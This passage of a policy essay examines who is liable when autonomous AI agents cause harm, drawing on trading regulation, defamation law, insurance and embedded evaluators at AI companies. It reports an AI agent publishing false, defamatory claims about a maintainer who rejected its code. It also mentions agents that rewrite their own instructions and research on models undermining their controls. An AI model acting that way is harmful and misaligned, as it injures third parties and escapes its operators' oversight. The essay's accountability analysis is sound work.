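| What software can check | Price, size and number of orders | Number of posts, but rarely whether they are true or welcome |
| Who usually bears the first loss | The firm or its customers | Strangers |
| What an offender can lose | Its licence and its capital | An account |

A platform could let an agent post only through a registered sponsor, which would act something like a broker. The sponsor would know who operates the agent, cap its posts and answer for what it did. Agent identifiers would link each agent to its sponsor. An employer might sponsor its own agents, while a hobbyist might pay a company to do it.

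Sponsorship would work less well on public platforms than it does in trading, because traders can reach a stock exchange only through a member. An operator who didn't want a sponsor could open an ordinary account and pretend to be a person. Sponsors would also charge for the risk, which could put off hobbyists whose agents do useful work.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law makes the person responsible for a harm pay compensation. An AI agent has no money or legal standing, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it. Nobody checks compliance in advance, and a court decides whether the defendant met their duty only after the victim has found someone to sue and brought a case.

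Operators would most often face a claim of *negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care. The case is strong if an operator lets an agent publish posts about named people without reading the posts first, because reading a post takes a few minutes and the damage can last for years.

Rules that depend on what someone knew or intended fit agents badly. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who never read their agent's post can say they knew nothing about it, so not checking could be legally safer than checking. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, whose title sums up the difficulty. A court can avoid the problem by asking what precautions the operator took.

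Under *strict liability*, the operator pays for the harm even if they were careful. This is simpler for victims, who don't have to find out what happened on a stranger's computer. But it could discourage harmless projects, since even a careful operator can't predict everything an agent will do. One compromise would be to apply strict liability only when an agent does something its operator could easily have held for review, such as publishing an accusation.

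A developer's duty is to design a reasonably safe product and warn people about its dangers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not damaged reputations, and it exempts free open-source software developed outside a business.

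Developers and operators will often blame each other. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the default personality file in OpenClaw invites the agent to rewrite it. A victim could call this a defect, while the developer could point to combative lines the operator may have added. If both are at fault, some legal systems let the victim collect full damages from either one and leave the two to split the cost. This helps a victim who can find only one of them, but it can also make a wealthy developer pay mostly for someone else's carelessness.

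None of these rules deters much if victims rarely find the operator. Suppose a post does $20,000 of harm and one victim in ten manages to sue successfully. The operator can then expect to pay

0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000

per harmful post. An operator who cared only about money would spend no more than $2,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm. A court could in theory make up the difference by awarding ten times the harm. But many hobbyists couldn't pay $200,000, and a threat to take more than someone owns adds little.

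### When the supervisor takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a supervisor who takes the blame without having had control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Passi and Singh apply the idea to agents. Builders decide how an agent acts, but its users bear the consequences when it fails. They add that responsibility often shifts before anything goes wrong, through purchasing decisions, default settings and documentation. A company might write a policy requiring employees to check every action, then give them more prompts than they can check.

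When an employee of such a company approves a harmful command, the log makes it easy to blame them. But about 86 percent of Anthropic's paid testers also approved a dangerous command. If most people would make the same mistake, the company's decision to rely on that check was more careless than the employee's approval.

The SEC charged Knight itself, though the staff who received the 97 emails could have taken the blame. The SEC's complaints were mostly about things that only the firm could have provided, such as better controls and written procedures for handling incidents.

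Liability rules for agents could likewise place responsibility on whoever controlled the relevant risk. An employer would be liable to outsiders for its agents' actions whether or not an employee had clicked "allow". To shift blame to the employee, it would have to show that the employee had enough time, information and authority to refuse. Relevant evidence would include records of what the prompt displayed, how many prompts the employee received that day and how many planted errors reviewers usually catch.

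A developer that advertises its users as "always in control", as OpenAI did, should not be able to use a user's approval as a complete defence. This would be fairest to ordinary customers who rely on default settings.

The operator in the matplotlib case, by contrast, had control and declined to use it. They chose the agent's task and could have read its posts, but they told it not to ask them about comments. Holding them responsible therefore wouldn't make them a crumple zone.

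### Contracts, audits and incident reports

A company that buys an agent can use the contract to get evidence it might need if something goes wrong. Passi and Singh advise companies not to depend on the vendor's goodwill at that point. Before adopting an agent, a company should secure access to incident logs, the right to an independent assessment, and clear rules on how long the vendor keeps data and when it must disclose it. The customer or its auditor checks whether the vendor complies. If the vendor doesn't, the customer can end the contract or sue.

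Small customers may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers. Contracts also seldom help outsiders, since a maintainer can't usually enforce an agreement between an operator and a model company. A platform could partly fix this if its own terms required operators to give relevant log entries to anyone their agents have harmed, and it could close the accounts of those who refuse.

Contracts shouldn't let a company hand off all its responsibility. Under the EU's trading rules, a firm stays fully responsible for software it buys and must know enough about it to comply. A similar rule for agents would stop an operator from responding to every complaint by blaming its supplier.

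Incident reports can reveal faults that no single victim would recognise. One maintainer who receives a strange pull request may blame a careless user, but fifty similar reports about the same model version suggest a fault in the model. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident, how to report it and who may demand disclosure. Their definition covers an agent's unauthorised use of tools and results that can't be trusted, as well as security breaches.

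Rules could require operators of agents on public platforms to report serious incidents to the platform and the developer, and developers could pass on patterns to a regulator. Incidents that nobody reported are difficult to check for. Trading firms in the EU have to compare their own records with those of the exchanges, which exposes missing entries. A platform could similarly compare the complaints it has received with the incidents the operator has reported.

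An operator that hides an incident should face a clearly higher penalty than one that reports it. Otherwise, an operator that reports honestly is mainly giving investigators evidence against itself. UK AISI reported its agents' behaviour to GitHub and published an account, but outsiders had to uncover what OpenAI's agents were doing on DseWiki.

### Certification and insurance

An independent body could test an operator's controls against a published standard and certify the operator if it passes. The certificate would show platforms that the operator had met the standard, and they could refuse agents whose operators had lost their certificates. Certifiers would also need supervision, because a certifier that depends on fees from operators has a reason to be lenient.

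Knight's annual review shows the danger of certifying a list of controls without testing them under pressure. EU trading firms must test their systems each year with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. A certifier could similarly run a company's agents at twice their usual volume, insert some harmful actions and see how many get through.

Certificates can also go out of date quickly. EU trading firms must retest an algorithm after a substantial update and record who made and approved each change. An agent that can edit its own instructions might change several times in a day. Certifying controls that the agent can't alter, such as its posting cap, its logs and the means of stopping it, would therefore be more practical than certifying how it will behave.

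Insurance is more useful to victims because it provides money to compensate them. A platform could require operators of certain agents to show proof of insurance and suspend those whose policies lapse. If one operator in 200 causes $50,000 of harm each year, the average annual cost is $250 per operator, plus the insurer's expenses. An insurer could charge less to operators who hold their agents' accusations for review, which would give them a financial reason to take a precaution that mostly benefits other people.

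Insurers, however, have little history to base prices on. One faulty model update could also cause thousands of claims at once, which is harder to insure against than separate accidents. Policies usually exclude deliberate harm, so someone defamed on purpose might get nothing. Even $250 a year is a lot for a volunteer whose agent fixes typing errors, so compulsory insurance would make most sense for agents that handle other people's money or publish statements about them.

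### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside two of the largest AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and share their conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators need to be independent, for example by owning no shares in the company they assess.

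The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto the team's published conclusions but can require some redactions.

In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which important findings rested on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

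OpenAI followed by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as independently evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Two of the assessors have published details of their arrangements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

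Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower six-week project. Its staff can review some of OpenAI's internal tests and the unedited reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is unusually open about the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment for the work, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

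Transluce adds that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but made the same criticism.

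Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner's regulator can order changes. METR and the assessors at OpenAI can publish what they find, which puts some pressure on a company, but they can't order it to do anything.

Even a much stronger inspector inside an AI developer couldn't see most of what an independent operator does. METR might find that a model is too willing to write personal attacks, but it wouldn't see the personality file on a hobbyist's computer or the hobbyist's instruction to respond without asking. Apollo's work covers OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models, not what customers do with them. These inspections could still help indirectly, because a model that is less willing to defame people is safer whoever uses it.

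### One defamatory post and everyone behind it

An agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh could run on a rented server, use models from three companies and post through an anonymous account on a code-hosting site that also hosts its blog. After a maintainer rejects its code, it could publish false claims about her.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have prevented | What a court or regulator could order |
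|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's instructions, its freedom to publish and any complaints it reported | The post, by reading it first | Pay damages, delete the post, stop the agent and hand over logs |
| Developer of the agent software | That agents using it can publish and change their own instructions | Unreviewed posts about named people, by blocking them by default | Change the default, or pay if the design was defective |
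| Each model company | The requests sent to its own model | The draft, if its model had refused to write it | Keep and disclose account records, or suspend the customer |
| Code host | The rejected code, the public argument and the post | Some posts, through rules and caps for agents | Keep records, disclose sign-up details and remove the post |
| Server company | Who pays for the machine, but probably not what the agent writes | Very little in advance | Identify the customer or switch off the machine |

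Model companies would find it hard to intervene because each sees only part of the work. One model might collect facts about the maintainer's career, which could be for a friendly profile. Another might draft the post from notes that look accurate, and a third might only format and upload it. The company whose model wrote the draft would have the best chance of preventing the harm, but it couldn't easily tell which claims were false.

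The code host has a more complete view of what happened in public. Shambaugh notes that the agent that attacked him used GitHub's command-line tool to blog, comment and open its pull request. GitHub was therefore better placed than any one model company to connect the rejection with the attack, at least once somebody complained.

To identify the operator, the maintainer could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the code host to disclose the account's email and network addresses. These might lead to the server company, and a second order could require that company to disclose who pays for the server. Courts often want to see that a claim is serious before they unmask an anonymous speaker, which protects critics from companies that only want to learn their names. The search can fail at any step, for example if the operator used a false name and a prepaid card.

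Accountability can also fail because someone deletes the records. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of what it had done. A legal duty on platforms and model companies to preserve records after a credible complaint would make such requests more likely to succeed. The duty would cost them little and wouldn't require them to decide who was right.

Even if the maintainer finds the operator, it may be unclear whether the agent acted alone, as it was in Shambaugh's case. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which raised a possible financial motive, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists. If liability depended on intent, the outcome could depend entirely on questions like these. A rule based on precautions would make the operator liable whether they ordered the attack or let the agent publish unread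 posts, and the court could use evidence of intent to decide how much they should pay.

### Operators abroad and operators nobody can find

Extending a law to people in other countries is easier than collecting money from them through the courts. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output people use there. To enforce such a law, an authority needs something within its reach, such as a local office, a bank account or a partner willing to cooperate. A hobbyist on another continent may have none of these. Within the EU, Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to complicate the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and they doubt that governments have enough technical staff.

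Countries also disagree about what counts as defamation. The SPEECH Act, a US law passed in 2010, stops American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as US law does or the defendant would also have lost under US law. It is meant to keep people from silencing American critics by suing them in countries with stricter laws. As a result, someone in London could win a case against an operator in Texas and collect nothing.

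Stock markets reduce this problem by making foreign traders go through a firm that the local regulator can reach. Sponsors could fill that role for agents if a platform required each sponsor to have an office and insurance in a country where it operates. A platform's penalties also apply across borders, because a suspended account stops working everywhere.

When nobody can find an agent's operator, the most useful response may be to help the victim directly. In the UK, motor insurers pay into a scheme that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Large platforms and model companies could pay into a similar fund to cover victims' legal costs and the work of correcting false claims. The fund would do little to deter anonymous operators, and honest companies would pay for the conduct of others.

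### Moving duties to companies that can be found

Operators are hard to find, which is the main reason to place duties on larger companies instead. Existing law limits the duties that can be placed on platforms. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects them from liability for what users post. In the EU, a host is exempt from liability for illegal content until it knows about it, and must then act quickly to stay exempt. It is less clear whether such protections cover a company whose own model generated the text.

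Platforms can remove a post, preserve the evidence and limit an account, so it is reasonable to require them to do so. Making them liable for every false statement an agent makes would go too far. They can't check most accusations, so they would probably remove many true ones to be safe, and a small volunteer site might close.

The law could require hosting companies to verify their customers' identities, much as trading firms investigate clients. This would help victims trace operators, but it would also take away anonymity from dissidents who rent servers for good reasons. Shutting down a server is also a crude remedy, because the same server may run many other things. The rule would not apply to operators who run their agents on a computer at home.

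Placing duties on model companies would affect many operators at once. The companies could refuse to draft obvious attacks, act on complaints about customers and keep records for investigators. But they can't detect every harmful project without closely monitoring private requests, and operators can move to open-weight models. If model companies had to pay for all the harm their customers' agents cause, they might stop serving hobbyists.

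The trading rules suggest a more limited approach, in which a company is responsible for an agent when it gives the agent access without making sure that someone else can be held responsible. A large platform that registers an agent with a known, insured sponsor would have to keep records and act on complaints, but the sponsor would pay for any harm. If the platform knowingly admits an agent with no sponsor, it would pay for the harm itself. A credible complaint would have to count as knowledge, because otherwise platforms would have a reason to avoid finding out which accounts belong to agents.
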